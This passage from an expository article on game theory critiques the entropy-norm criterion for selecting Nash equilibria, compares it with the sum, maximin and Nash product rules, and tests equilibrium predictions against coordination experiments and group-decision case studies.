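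A similar problem affects the lower places in the ranking. Leoneti and Prataviera propose ranking all the equilibria by applying the criterion repeatedly. If we remove the winner each time and rescale what is left, NE3 comes first and NE4 second, but NE1 and NE2 then tie. The original distances put NE1 ahead of NE2. An analyst who wants a complete ranking therefore has to decide whether to rescale after each round.

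### Why two equilibria usually tie

Trips B and D tie because of the rescaling. When a list has only two equilibria, rescaling sets the lower value of each measure to 0 and the higher to 1. If one equilibrium is more equal and the other has the larger norm, their coordinates are (1,0) and (0,1), which are equally far from (1,1). The sizes of the differences don't matter, so an equilibrium with payoffs of 99 and 100 ties with one that gives each player 1.

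The criterion can't choose between the two equilibria of Game B, even though their entropies differ by only 0.0014 and one norm is more than twice the other. The choice depends entirely on the tie-break: one that favours entropy selects 40 each, and one that favours the norm selects 90 and 100.

Selfish players in Game A also face a tie. The equal equilibrium, with payoffs of 110 each, has a larger total than the unequal one, with payoffs of 75 and 140 (220 against 215). But its norm is smaller (155.6 against 158.8) because squaring puts extra weight on the largest payoff.

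Adding a third equilibrium breaks the tie in Game B, but which equilibrium the criterion selects depends on the one we add. When we added 60 and 20, it selected 90 and 100. Suppose the third strategy instead pays 5 each when both players use it. The lowest norm is now 7.1, which raises the rescaled norm of 40 each from 0 to 0.39 and cuts its distance to 0.61. The equilibrium with 90 and 100 is again the least equal of the three, so its distance is 1 and the criterion now selects 40 each.

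This is a serious fault. Nobody would choose the equilibrium that gives each player 5 over either of the original equilibria, so adding it should not affect the choice between them. The criterion also selects an outcome that gives both players less than half of what they could have had.

Before calculating anything, the analyst could remove any equilibrium that is worse for every player than another on the list. This would leave only 90 and 100 in all three versions of Game B and remove trip B from the students' list. A fixed scale would also help. Entropy ranges from 0 to ln n, so the analyst can divide it by ln n, and can divide the measure of size by a reference amount chosen in advance. The entropies of Game B's two equilibria then become 0.998 and 1, so the small difference between them gets little weight.

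### Why the norm rewards concentration

The norm gives extra weight to large individual payoffs, which is a problem even when there are many equilibria. Payoffs of 10 and 1 have a norm of about 10.0, while payoffs of 6 each have a norm of about 8.5, even though the second pair has a larger total and a higher minimum payoff. For any fixed total, the norm is smallest when everyone gets the same amount and largest when one player gets everything, so it works against the entropy score it is supposed to complement.

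In Schelling's $100 puzzle, selfish players have five strict equilibria if they may claim only $10, $30, $50, $70 or $90.

| Division | Rescaled entropy | Rescaled norm | Distance to (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 and $50 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $70 and $30 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| $90 and $10 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The criterion ranks a 70–30 split above an even one, although the total is the same, and ranks the even split no higher than 90–10. It also doesn't determine which player should get the $70, so it doesn't give the players a way to coordinate. Nearly everyone who tried Schelling's original puzzle claimed $50.

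Replacing the norm with the sum of utilities removes this fault. In the $100 puzzle, the sum is the same for every division, so only entropy matters and the even split ranks first. In Game A, 110 each becomes best on both measures. On a fixed scale where the game's largest equilibrium total is 1, Game B's richer equilibrium has a distance of about 0.002 and its equal equilibrium has a distance of 0.58.

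Even the repaired version needs the step that removes equilibria worse for everybody. Without it, if one equilibrium has payoffs of 1,000 and 50 and another has 700 and 49, the method would select the second because its shares are slightly more equal. The reference total also determines how much weight the size of the total payoff gets relative to equality. If the reference is large enough, all the totals are small and similar relative to it, so equality determines the choice.

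### Which utilities to use

Since utility has no natural unit, the criterion needs a scale common to all the players, and a small change in one player's scale can alter the result. In Game B, multiplying all of Row's utilities by 1.1 gives 99 and 100 at one equilibrium and 44 and 40 at the other. The utilities at the first equilibrium are now both more equal and larger, so the tie disappears.

If some players have positive utilities and others negative ones, the shares can be negative, which leaves the entropy undefined because negative numbers have no real logarithm. If everyone's utility is negative, the shares are positive, but larger losses give a higher norm. For two players, losing 10 each gives a norm of 14.1, while losing 1 each gives only 1.4. Adding a large enough constant to everyone's utility makes all the utilities positive, but it also changes the shares and therefore the entropy.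 Utilities of -10 and -20 become 15 and 5 if we add 25 to each, and 90 and 80 if we add 100.

Measuring payoffs in money avoids these difficulties when the players divide gains. Another option is to rescale each player's utilities so that the worst outcome in the game counts as 0 and the best as 1. This makes the numbers comparable by treating everyone's best outcome as equally valuable, which is itself a judgement about fairness. Someone who barely cares which trip the group takes would count as much as someone who cares a great deal.

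Fehr-Schmidt utilities already include a penalty for inequality. With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, payoffs of 90 and 100 in Game B become utilities of 85 and 97.5. Ranking equilibria by the entropy of these utilities penalises the same inequality a second time. An analyst can avoid this by using the utilities to find the equilibria and the money payoffs to rank them.

### Comparing the criterion with simpler rules

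Three older rules also rank outcomes by everyone's utilities. The sum rule applies efficiency to utilities, selecting the outcome with the largest total. Maximin selects the outcome with the highest utility for the worst-off player. The Nash product, from Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies the players' gains in utility over what they would get without an agreement, and selects the outcome with the largest product. If everyone gets zero without an agreement, this is the product of their utilities.

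| Game | Entropy-norm | Sum | Maximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | tie | 110, 110 | 110, 110 | 110, 110 |
| Game B | tie | 90, 100 | 90, 100 | 90, 100 |
| Game B with 60, 20 added | 90, 100 | 90, 100 | 90, 100 | 90, 100 |
| Game B with 5, 5 added | 40, 40 | 90, 100 | 90, 100 | 90, 100 |
| Equilibria of 190, 95 and 120, 100 | tie | 190, 95 | 120, 100 | 190, 95 |
| $100 puzzle with five possible claims | tie between 70–30 and 30–70 | all tie | 50–50 | 50–50 |

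These results assume selfish players and a fallback of zero. In Games A and B, all three simpler rules give a clear answer, but the entropy-norm criterion does not. None of the three would rank payoffs of 40 each above payoffs of 90 and 100, whatever other equilibria were being ranked.

The simpler rules also have weaknesses. The sum rule can't rank different divisions of a fixed total. Maximin considers only the worst-off player's payoff, so in the fifth game it selects an equilibrium that gives Column 5 more points but Row 70 fewer.

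The Nash product lies between them because it compares proportional changes. Moving from payoffs of 190 and 95 to 120 and 100 reduces Row's payoff by 37% and raises Column's by about 5%, so the product falls. Moving from $70 and $30 to $50 each lowers one player's payoff by 29% and raises the other's by 67%, so the product rises. Multiplying one player's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking doesn't change. This makes the Nash product more suitable than the other rules when the analyst doesn't know how to compare the players' utilities.

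However, the Nash product requires a fallback payoff for each player, and the choice of fallbacks can change the ranking. In the fifth game, Column can guarantee 90 by playing C1. If we subtract that from Column's payoffs but leave Row's fallback at zero, the product is 950 for the unequal equilibrium and 1,200 for the more equal one, so the more equal one ranks higher. But Row can guarantee 120 by playing R2. If we subtract that as well, the products are 350 and 0, and the unequal equilibrium ranks higher again.

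Risk dominance also compares products, but it ranks equilibria by how safe they are, whereas the Nash product measures how good an outcome is compared with no agreement. The Nash product alone therefore gives no reason to expect people who can't talk to choose the outcome that maximizes it. One possible reason comes from Misyak and Chater's theory of virtual bargaining, which Radzvilas (2016) discusses in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*. In this theory, each player works out what the group would agree to if its members could negotiate, then plays their own part in that agreement.

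### Choosing a wastewater plant

Leoneti later made the entropy-norm criterion one option among several. *A Multi-Criteria and Multi-Agent Framework for supporting complex decision-making processes* (Leoneti, Bañares-Alcántara and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for groups whose members judge the same options by different standards. The analyst asks the members what matters to them, calculates their utilities and finds the Nash equilibria. If there are several, the analyst applies a social welfare function, which is a rule, such as the sum or maximin, that ranks outcomes by everyone's utilities. Leoneti and colleagues leave the choice of function to the analyst, since it depends on the group's ethical principles.

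In a trial of the procedure, five Brazilian civil engineers chose among six designs for a wastewater plant in an imaginary town of 40,000 people. The engineers ranked six criteria: construction cost, running cost, two measures of pollution, land area and sludge. A formula turned these rankings into utilities. The game had four pure-strategy equilibria, and in each one all five engineers chose the same design.

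| Plant | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.001 | 0.393 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.662 | 1.314 |
| C | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.590 |
| D | 0.034 | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.091 | 0.150 | 0.467 |
| E | 0.107 | 0.285 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.193 | 0.801 |

The simple rules select different plants this time. Plant B has the largest sum, mainly because Expert 5 likes it so much. But it needs 124,400 square metres of land, compared with 19,200 for plant E, and Expert 1 considered land the most important criterion. Maximin selects plant E, whose lowest utility is 0.083. So does the Nash product, which is more than ten times as large for E as for B.

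Leoneti and colleagues didn't apply the entropy-norm criterion here, but we can apply it to their figures. Plant E ranks first with a distance of 0.75, followed by B at 1.00, C at 1.13 and D at 1.19. E's first place depends on including C and D, which nobody would end up with. All five experts get less from D than from E, yet removing D increases E's distance to 0.91. If we also remove C, B and E tie.

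When Leoneti and colleagues asked the experts which plants they would accept, E was the only one that all five named. This supports maximin and the Nash product over the sum, although the evidence comes from a single group whose decision had no consequences. F would have won a vote for the best plant, as the first choice of two experts, but it was not an equilibrium, and Expert 4 would not accept it because of the land it required.

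The experts' answers also cast doubt on the utilities. Among the four equilibria, the formula gives Expert 1 the highest utility at plant C, a plant Expert 1 would not accept. Expert 2 named C as the best plant, but the formula gives Expert 2 the lowest utility of the four there. A welfare function can't correct errors like these, because it takes the utilities as given.

The utility formula also makes the same plant look much more unequal in a large group than in a small one. A player's utility is the product of scores between 0 and 1 that measure how close each member's proposal is to the player's ideal and how similar it is to the player's own proposal. When all five experts propose the same plant, the similarity scores are all 1, so a player's utility is their closeness score for that plant, raised to the fifth power. A closeness score of 0.9 gives a utility of 0.59, and a score of 0.5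 gives 0.03.

We can undo the fifth power by taking the fifth root of each utility. Expert 1's 0.001 at plant B becomes 0.25, and Expert 5's 0.662 becomes 0.92. The sums are then about 3.33 for B and 3.41 for E, so the sum rule also selects E. The rules disagreed because of the fifth power. Maximin and the Nash product select the same plant either way, because taking the same root of everyone's utility doesn't change the order of the lowest utilities or of the products.

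A smaller example in the same paper shows that the rules can all select an equilibrium that most players like less than the alternative. Three players have utilities of 0.826, 0.137 and 0.146 at the first equilibrium and 0.029, 0.626 and 0.243 at the second. The sum, maximin, the Nash product and the entropy-norm criterion all select the first, but two of the three players prefer the second, so it would win a majority vote.

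### Choosing the rule itself

People who disagree about the outcome may disagree about the rule for the same reasons. In the wastewater example, Expert 5 would do best under the sum rule and Expert 1 under maximin. Suzuki and Leoneti therefore treat the choice of a rule as another game, an approach they call meta-level.

Suppose two players face an ordinary game, called level 0. At level 1, each player chooses a rule for deciding what to do at level 0. At level 2, each chooses a rule for choosing that rule, and so on. The process converges if it reaches a level where the outcome is the same whichever rules the players choose.

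Leoneti and Suzuki report how often this happens (in *Human-Centric Decision and Negotiation Support for Societal Transitions*, a conference volume edited by Duarte, Zaraté and colleagues, 2024). They considered every two-player game in which each player has two strategies and only the players' rankings of the four outcomes matter. Four outcomes can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed, which gives 75 × 75 = 5,625 games. They combined these games with every pair drawn from seven rules, including Nash equilibrium and maximin, for a total of 118,125 cases.

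Some rules leave more than one outcome, so Leoneti and Suzuki also had to assume what players expect when this happens. They tried three assumptions: that players expect the best, the worst, or the average of the remaining outcomes.

| Level | Expecting the best | Expecting the worst | Expecting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 46% | 38% |
| 2 | 99% | 73% | 69% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 73% |

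Higher levels added almost nothing. About a quarter of the cases never converged unless the players were optimistic.

Leoneti and Suzuki conclude that the approach can solve every game of this kind if players are optimistic. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of optimism. When a rule can't choose between two outcomes, players who both expect the better one have already solved the selection problem that the method was supposed to solve. In the Battle of the Sexes, it isn't even clear which outcome is better, since each player prefers a different one.

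The prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on this assumption. In an earlier analysis, Leoneti and Suzuki let the players choose between Nash equilibrium and general metarationality, a rule under which a player won't leave an outcome if the other player could respond in a way that makes the move unprofitable. Mutual cooperation passes this test because the other player could answer a defection by defecting too. Mutual defection also passes. Optimistic players converged on cooperation and pessimistic players on defection, while players who expected the average didn't converge. When Leoneti and Suzuki let players choose among seven rules, pessimistic players no longer always converged in the prisoner's dilemma.

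The results provide little evidence about the entropy-norm criterion, which was not one of the seven rules. Convergence also does not make an outcome fair, since players can converge on one that is bad for both of them.

### A different use of entropy

The similarly named selection method in *Entropic Selection of Nash Equilibrium* (Alioğulları and Barlo, 2012) uses a simplified form of entropy to measure how precisely players must predict one another's behaviour, not how they share the payoffs.

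For each player at an equilibrium, the method counts the pure strategies that could be best responses if the others behaved as expected or very slightly differently. A small error in predicting the others wouldn't affect what the player should do if the count is one, but it might if the count is higher. The method favours equilibria with low counts.

At the mixed equilibrium of Game B, each player is indifferent between two strategies, so each has a count of two. At either strict equilibrium, each has a count of one, because the equilibrium strategy is strictly better than the alternative. It remains better if the other player's behaviour changes by a small enough amount.

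The same reasoning applies to every strict equilibrium, so they all receive the lowest possible count for every player. Alioğulları and Barlo revised and renamed the method in *Tenacious Selection of Nash Equilibrium* (2016), which proves that it selects all strict equilibria whenever a game has any. In Game B, it eliminates the mixed equilibrium but does not choose between the equilibrium with payoffs of 90 and 100 and the one with payoffs of 40 each.

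The method is still useful for removing weak equilibria before ranking the rest. In Torsell's division game, for example, it keeps the equal split and removes the equilibrium in which both players claim 7.5, which is weak because claiming 5 would be an equally good response.

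## Checking predictions against experiments without communication

The selection rules described so far often disagree, so we need experiments to find out when each one works. In the experiments below, players chose separately and could not talk. A rule may predict most individual choices correctly even though many pairs fail to coordinate. For example, if 60% of the players in each role aim for one equilibrium and 40% aim for the other, 48% of pairs will fail to coordinate. We therefore need to know how often pairs coordinated as well as what individuals chose.

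### Equality, risk and total payoff

Games A and B come from an experiment in which López-Pérez and colleagues gave 126 students in Madrid a sheet with six games. The students could answer in any order and change their answers until the end, and they never learned what anyone else had chosen. A die roll then determined which game counted for money. The students had no chance to learn from experience, so their choices show how people play these games the first time.

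The table lists the games by how often choices matched the equity principle, which selects the equilibrium with the smallest gap in money payoffs. The envy threshold is the value of α above which the player who is behind at the less equal equilibrium would rather deviate from it.

| More equal equilibrium | Less equal equilibrium | Risk dominance selects | Envy threshold | Choices matching the equity principle |
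|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 120 | 90, 160 | 120, 120 | 0.07 | 82.5% |
| 110, 110 (Game A) | 75, 140 | 110, 110 | 0.08 | 77.0% |
| 115, 115 | 120, 105 | 115, 115 | 0.20 | 71.4% |
| 120, 100 | 190, 95 | 190, 95 | 0.16 | 59.5% |
| 90, 90 | 110, 100 | 90, 90 | 1 + 9β | 59.5% |
| 40, 40 (Game B) | 90, 100 | 90, 100 | 7 + 2β | 37.3% |

Over all six games, the equity principle matched 64.6% of choices, risk dominance 65.6% and efficiency 51.6%. Equity and risk dominance scored almost the same partly because they select the same equilibrium in four of the games. In the other two, equity matched more choices when the alternative pays 190 and 95, and risk dominance matched more in Game B. A different set of games could easily have put either rule ahead.

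The choices fit the envy thresholds fairly well. In the first four games, Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution contains enough people above the threshold to eliminate the less equal equilibrium, so the model predicts that everyone will aim for the more equal one. Between 60% and 83% of students did. In the last two games, nobody in the distribution is envious enough to leave the less equal equilibrium, and the equity principle predicted the choices less well.

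In one experiment, 59.5% of students aimed for 90 each when they could have had 110 for one player and 100 for the other. Envy cannot explain this choice. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) points out that the strategy leading to 90 each was also safe. It paid 90 whatever the other player did, while a player who aimed for the richer equilibrium got nothing if the other did not.

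When López-Pérez and colleagues matched every Row player with every Column player, they found that many pairs would have failed to coordinate. In Game A, 59% of pairs reached the equal equilibrium, 5% reached the unequal one and 36% mismatched. In Game B, 39% reached the richer equilibrium, 14% reached the equal one and 47% mismatched. Given what the others chose, aiming for equality in Game B reduced Row players' payoffs by an average of 28 points and Column players' by 36.

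Averages also hide differences between people. López-Pérez and colleagues looked for the combination of rules that best described individual students, assuming each student followed one rule in all six games but sometimes made mistakes. They considered some simpler rules besides the selection rules. A maximum-payoff player aims for their highest payoff in the table. A level-1 player assumes the other player chooses at random, and a level-2 player assumes the other is a level-1 player.

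In the best model with five rules, equity described 33% of the students, risk dominance 27%, maximum payoff 17%, and level-1 and level-2 about 11% each. The model still got 19% of choices wrong. The shares are also rough, because six choices are weak evidence of which rule a student follows. Someone who chose at random would match any given rule in at least four of the six games about a third of the time.

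The equity principle did much worse in a second experiment, with 94 students and six new games. This time risk dominance always selected the less equal equilibrium.

| More equal equilibrium | Less equal equilibrium | Extra total at the less equal equilibrium | Choices matching the equity principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 75 | 70, 40 | −40 | 55.3% |
| 70, 70 | 80, 60 | 0 | 54.3% |
| 75, 65 | 85, 55 | 0 | 45.7% |
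| 50, 50 | 70, 55 | 25 | 28.7% |
| 65, 50 | 60, 90 | 35 | 13.8% |
| 50, 40 | 120, 100 | 130 | 6.4% |

The equity principle matched 34% of choices, and risk dominance matched 66%. Fewer students chose equality when they had to give up more total payoff for it.

López-Pérez and colleagues had predicted almost exactly this order from the first experiment. In that experiment, the share of students who chose the more equal equilibrium fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points of extra total payoff at the less equal one, and rose by about 1.8 percentage points for every 10 points of extra inequality. But the same estimates predict that 64% of choices in the new games will match the equity principle, almost twice the actual figure.

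The most likely reason is that the more equal equilibrium in the first experiment was usually also the risk-dominant one, so the estimates attributed to equality some choices that students made for safety. The game with 75 each shows how strong the desire for safety can be. Equity, efficiency and payoff dominance all select the equal equilibrium, yet only 55% of students aimed for it and half of all pairs mismatched. A player who aims for 75 gets only 15 after a mismatch, while the other strategy guarantees Row at least 50 and Column at least 40.

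Exact equality seems to have no special appeal. The game with payoffs of 70 each and the game with payoffs of 75 and 65 are nearly identical in total payoff, extra inequality and risk. Students chose the more equal equilibrium slightly more often in the first game (54%) than in the second (46%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When the unequal equilibrium is better for both players

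In Game B, both players earn less by choosing equality. Chmura, Kube and colleagues (2005), in *Testing (beliefs about) social preferences*, studied a similar choice between an equal equilibrium and an unequal one that paid more. Pairs reached the unequal equilibrium less often when the gap between its payoffs was larger. But as López-Pérez and colleagues note, most players still aimed for it in most versions of the game.

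Gueye, Quérou and Soubeyran (2020), in *Social Preferences and Coordination*, find these results hard to interpret. Chmura and colleagues divided 280 people among seven versions, which left only about 20 pairs for each. Since different people played each version, some of the differences may come from the people rather than the payoffs.

Gueye and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn that points to risk instead. One player chose between a safe payoff and relying on a partner to do what was best for both. Players remained cautious even when the two players' payoffs were nearly equal, so a dislike of inequality probably did not cause their caution.

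Much larger payoff gaps did little to discourage players from choosing the option that led to them in an experiment at Osaka University. Aoyagi, Nishimura and Okano (2021), in *Voluntary redistribution mechanism in asymmetric coordination games*, had 124 subjects play six games in which each player chooses X or Y. If both choose Y, each gets 100. If both choose X, Row gets far more than Column, as the table shows, and Column gets more than 100 in the common-interest games but less than 100 in the conflicting-interest games.

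| Type of game | Payoffs if both choose X | α above which Column always prefers Y |
|---|---|---|
| Common interest | 220, 110 | 0.60 |
| Common interest | 440, 110 | 0.19 |
| Common interest | 660, 110 | 0.11 |
| Conflicting interest | 160, 80 | 1.50 |
| Conflicting interest | 320, 80 | 0.30 |
| Conflicting interest | 480, 80 | 0.17 |

The equity principle selects 100 each in every game, but in the common-interest games only 1% of pairs both chose Y, while 81% both chose X.

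This result also fits poorly with Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, in which 70% of people have an α of at least 0.5. All of them should choose Y as Column when X would pay 440 and 110 or 660 and 110. But Column players chose Y in only 19 of their 186 decisions in the common-interest games. Even if all 19 came from the two most unequal games, that would be only 15% of the decisions in those games. Subjects chose Y more often as inequality increased, so some apparently disliked inequality, but far fewer than the distribution implies.

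Two features of the experiment made X more attractive. X was always the risk-dominant choice, since a player lost 60 by unilaterally deviating from the X equilibrium and 40 by unilaterally deviating from the Y equilibrium. The instructions also included a formula that showed how each player's choice of X benefited the other. Subjects chose X less often in other sessions without the formula.

Column players' acceptance of so much inequality could reflect concern for the total payoff or self-interest, because Column earned slightly more at the unequal equilibrium. The three-player project game described earlier, from the 2018 working paper by Gueye and colleagues, separates these motives better because C's own payoffs are the same in both versions, but C's joining adds far more to the others' payoffs in the unequal one. The 2020 article reports the same experiment, with 270 subjects in 90 groups.

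Each group played ten rounds of each version, and about half the groups started with the unequal one. All players joined in 25% of the unequal rounds and 16% of the more equal ones. In the first ten rounds, before any group had seen both versions, these rates were 28.5% and 11.4%. Players in C's role joined 37% of the time in the unequal version and 19% in the more equal one. Gueye and colleagues attribute this difference to concern for the total payoff.

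But C had another reason to join more often in the unequal version. Joining costs C money only if somebody else stays out, and players in B's role joined 53% of the time in the unequal version, compared with 31% in the more equal one. If we treat the others' decisions as independent, joining cost C an average of about 16 points in the unequal version and 24 in the more equal one. A purely selfish C would still stay out, since joining never earns C more. But even a mild wish to help the others, equally strong in both versions, would lead more people to join when joining costs less.

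Gueye and colleagues also measured each subject's envy and guilt with ultimatum and dictator games. These measurements did not predict who would join the project, but a measure of risk aversion did. Estimates of α and β from one game may therefore fail to predict an individual's behaviour in another.

### When players prefer different equilibria

Schelling found that most people would accept the smaller of two prizes if a label such as "heads" helped both players make the same choice. Labels worked less well in later experiments with real money. López-Pérez and colleagues report that Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that labels helped much less once the players' payoffs differed by even a tiny amount. Isoni and colleagues add that in some versions of the Battle of the Sexes, players who could use a label to coordinate matched less often than they would have by choosing at random.

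Envy is an unlikely explanation for such a large effect. A player who gets $5 while the other gets $5.10 would prefer that both get nothing only if α were above 50. Crawford and colleagues suggested level-k reasoning instead. A player who expects the other to go after the larger prize will give way, but if both players reason like this, both give way and neither gets anything. The label would have let them coordinate, but the difference in payoffs distracts them from it. The pattern of mismatches reversed when the difference became large enough.

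In the Battle of the Sexes, the players get different amounts at each equilibrium and also disagree about which equilibrium is better. To find out which of these makes coordination difficult, Isoni and colleagues designed the Pizza Night game, which has unequal payoffs but no conflict of interest. A couple who cannot contact each other must choose between two pizzerias. The wife enjoys pizza more than her husband does, so she gains more than he does wherever they meet, but neither of them cares which restaurant it is.

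In the laboratory, players saw two discs on a grid and each decided which to claim. They got nothing if both claimed the same disc. In the Pizza Night game, either disc was worth £13 to one player and £8 to the other. The discs' positions did not affect the payoffs but could suggest who should take which. Players used these cues successfully despite the inequality. In other games, where one equilibrium paid both players more, inequality did not stop them from reaching it. Isoni and colleagues concluded that conflict of interest is the main barrier to coordination.

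People could be averse to inequality and still produce this result, because the gap in the Pizza Night game is the same at both equilibria, so inequality aversion gives players no reason to prefer either one. The poorer player would also need an α above 1.6 to prefer getting nothing. In a Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs, however, inequality aversion can make the conflict worse. A selfish player gains £5 from reaching their preferred equilibrium instead of the other one. With the average parameters from strategic games (α = 0.727 and β = 0.214), the difference in utility is equivalent to about £7.60.

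Hiding the payoffs only partly removes the effect of conflicting interests. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, found that when players knew only their own payoffs, those payoffs still influenced their choices, even though this could not help them coordinate. Cues had little effect in this case. When players had no exact information about anyone's payoffs, cues helped more, but not as much as when the players had no conflict of interest.

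The conflicting-interest games in Osaka also produced many mismatches. Both players chose X in 48% of pairs and Y in 8%. The remaining 45% failed to coordinate, compared with 18% in the common-interest games. Most Column players favored equality but did not hold out for it. When Aoyagi and colleagues let them dictate the result, 81% chose 100 each, but only 27% played Y when they had to coordinate with Row. Many apparently expected Row to choose X and preferred 80 points to a mismatch.

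Aoyagi and colleagues then let the players give each other money after seeing the result. Selfish players would give nothing, so this option should not change how they play. But the share of pairs in which both chose X rose from 48% to 70% in the conflicting-interest games and from 81% to 90% in the common-interest games. Since every session began without transfers, some of this increase may come from practice.

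In the more unequal conflicting-interest games, the gifts were large enough to make X worthwhile for Column. When X paid Row 480 and Column 80, Row gave Column about 42 points on average, raising Column's payoff to about 122, more than the 100 points available at the equal equilibrium.

Guilt explains these gifts only in part. As in the dictator game, the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that Row will give either nothing or enough to make the payoffs equal, which here is 200 points. But those who gave anything in this game gave about 74 on average. After both players chose X, Row also made a gift more often in the conflicting-interest games (52% of the time) than in the common-interest games (33%), although the payoff gaps were larger in the common-interest games. Aoyagi and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity, since Column had given up the chance of a better equilibrium by playing X.

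Another way to resolve the conflict is to recommend an equilibrium. In an experiment by Anbarcı and colleagues with 288 subjects in Istanbul, a computer made the recommendation. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a player told to give in will do so unless their α is above the threshold for that game, so we can compare the results with the 1999 distribution of α.

| Payoffs | Envy threshold | Predicted to give in | Gave in |
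|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 1 | 0.08 | 30% | 41% |
| 10 and 1 | 0.11 | 30% | 47% |
| 7 and 1 | 0.17 | 30% | 58% |
| 10 and 4 | 0.67 | 60% | 67% |
| 13 and 7 | 1.17 | 90% | 79% |
| 10 and 7 | 2.33 | 90% | 84% |

The predictions are reasonably close, given that Fehr and Schmidt chose the distribution to fit other games. But the distribution has no types with an α between 0 and 0.5, so it cannot account for the differences among the first three games.

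Subjects were also more willing to give in later in the session, when one player in each pair could choose whether to ask for recommendations. With payoffs of 7 and 1, the share who gave in rose from 58% to 81%. A fixed level of envy would not produce this increase, so experience or greater trust in the recommendation probably mattered too.

Recommendations helped most when the payoffs were similar. With payoffs of 10 and 7, the observed choices imply that about 79% of pairs would coordinate, up from 48% without recommendations. With payoffs of 13 and 1, the implied rate rises only from 30% to 42%.

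A difference between the players can act as a recommendation. Bigoni and colleagues compared results from the game described earlier, which has a strong and a weak player, with results from a version in which both players were equally strong. In that version, every pure-strategy equilibrium gives one player 76 and the other 24, but the players can't tell from the payoffs who should give way. When one player is stronger, the equilibria in which that player gives way stand out because they are less unequal.

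In the experiment, 432 subjects in Bologna played five sets of 15 rounds. Pairs with unequal strengths coordinated less often at first, but by the end they reached an equilibrium about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for equally strong pairs. Unequal pairs also had higher total payoffs. The strong players as a group were the less aggressive side in 97% of cases. Among equally strong players, reducing the number of equilibria from six to two did not change how often they coordinated.

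Equally strong players had difficulty partly because they could see a fair outcome that wasn't an equilibrium. If both chose the least aggressive option, each got 50, but either could get 76 by being more aggressive. More than a quarter of subjects chose the least aggressive option in the first round, and they tended to expect cooperative choices from others. Players became more aggressive in later rounds. An equal division can therefore attract players at first and still be a poor prediction of where they end up.

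### Making a prediction

Anyone predicting the outcome of a new two-player game should first ask whether the players prefer the same equilibrium and which equilibrium is risk dominant. The table below sorts the twelve games López-Pérez and colleagues used according to these two features.

| Players' preferences in money terms | Risk dominance selects | Games | Choices matching the equity principle |
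|---|---|---|---|
| Each prefers a different equilibrium | the more equal one | 3 | 71% to 83% |
| Each prefers a different equilibrium | the less equal one | 4 | 14% to 60% |
| Both prefer the less equal one | the more equal one | 1 | 60% |
| Both prefer the less equal one | the less equal one | 3 | 6% to 37% |
| Both prefer the more equal one | the less equal one | 1 | 55% |

The more equal equilibrium is a good prediction when it is also safer and the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. In the three games of this kind, choosing it reduced the players' combined payoff by at most 10 points.

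The unequal equilibrium is a good prediction when it pays both players more and is risk dominant. The common-interest games in Osaka fit this pattern, even though Row earned up to six times as much as Column. A larger earnings gap may lead fewer people to aim for the unequal equilibrium, as Chmura and colleagues found, but it seldom makes the equal one the more popular choice.

Outcomes are hardest to predict when the players disagree and equality is risky. In the four games of this kind, the share who chose the more equal equilibrium ranged from 14% to 60%, depending partly on how much total payoff they had to give up. In three of them, choices split almost evenly, and about half of all pairs mismatched. For such games, predicting frequent mismatches makes more sense than naming a single equilibrium. The same is true of the Battle of the Sexes, unless the players have a recommendation that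 both are willing to follow.

The Fehr-Schmidt model is most useful for predicting whether the player who gets less will accept an equilibrium, as it did with the recommendations in Istanbul. The analyst should also repeat the calculation for players who care about the total payoff. In Game A, envy and concern for the total both favour 110 each, and 77% of choices matched that prediction. When students chose between a 120/100 split and a 190/95 split, envy favoured the first and concern for the total favoured the second. Their choices divided 60 to 40, and 48% of pairs mismatched.

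## Checking predictions when a group decides together

Players who choose separately often fail to coordinate, even when they would all accept the same outcome. Talking removes much of this problem because each player can hear what the others propose before committing. The risk of failing to coordinate, and therefore risk dominance, should matter less when a group decides together.

When a group decides together, the outcome depends more on how it makes the decision. If everyone must agree, any member can block an option, so each person compares each option with what they would get if the talks failed. Under majority rule, the majority can ignore everyone else. An agreement that isn't binding will last only if nobody gains by breaking it. For instance, two selfish people who promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma will both defect unless something enforces the promise.

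### Five students who could not agree on trip D

The five students in the earlier example of the entropy-norm criterion were a real group at the University of São Paulo. According to Leoneti and Prataviera, most of them favoured trip D, which the criterion ranks first, but Student 1 firmly opposed it because the student already knew the place. The group settled on trip C, which is the furthest of the four equilibria from the criterion's best point. The students then rated how satisfied they were and how just they found the decision, and both averages were low.

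The criterion failed as a prediction. Leoneti and Prataviera instead use it as advice, arguing that trip D would have suited the group better and that the low ratings show that C was a poor choice. The ratings are consistent with this, but nobody knows how the students would have rated D, which would have taken Student 1 somewhere familiar. The case also gives no reason to prefer the criterion to simpler rules, since the sum rule and maximin select D too.

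The calculated utilities are a further problem:

| Trip | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Student 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.103 | 0.081 | 0.106 | 0.245 | 0.482 |
| D | 0.396 | 0.507 | 0.254 | 0.179 | 0.185 |

By the formula, Student 1 should have liked D almost four times as much as C. The formula scored the trips on eight criteria, and apparently none of them covered whether a student had already been to the destination. Leoneti and Prataviera also report that Student 1 was satisfied with the decision while others were not, and take this as support for the criterion, which rates C as very unequal. But in their figures, C is unequal because Student 5 gains so much from it, and Student 1 is among the losers.

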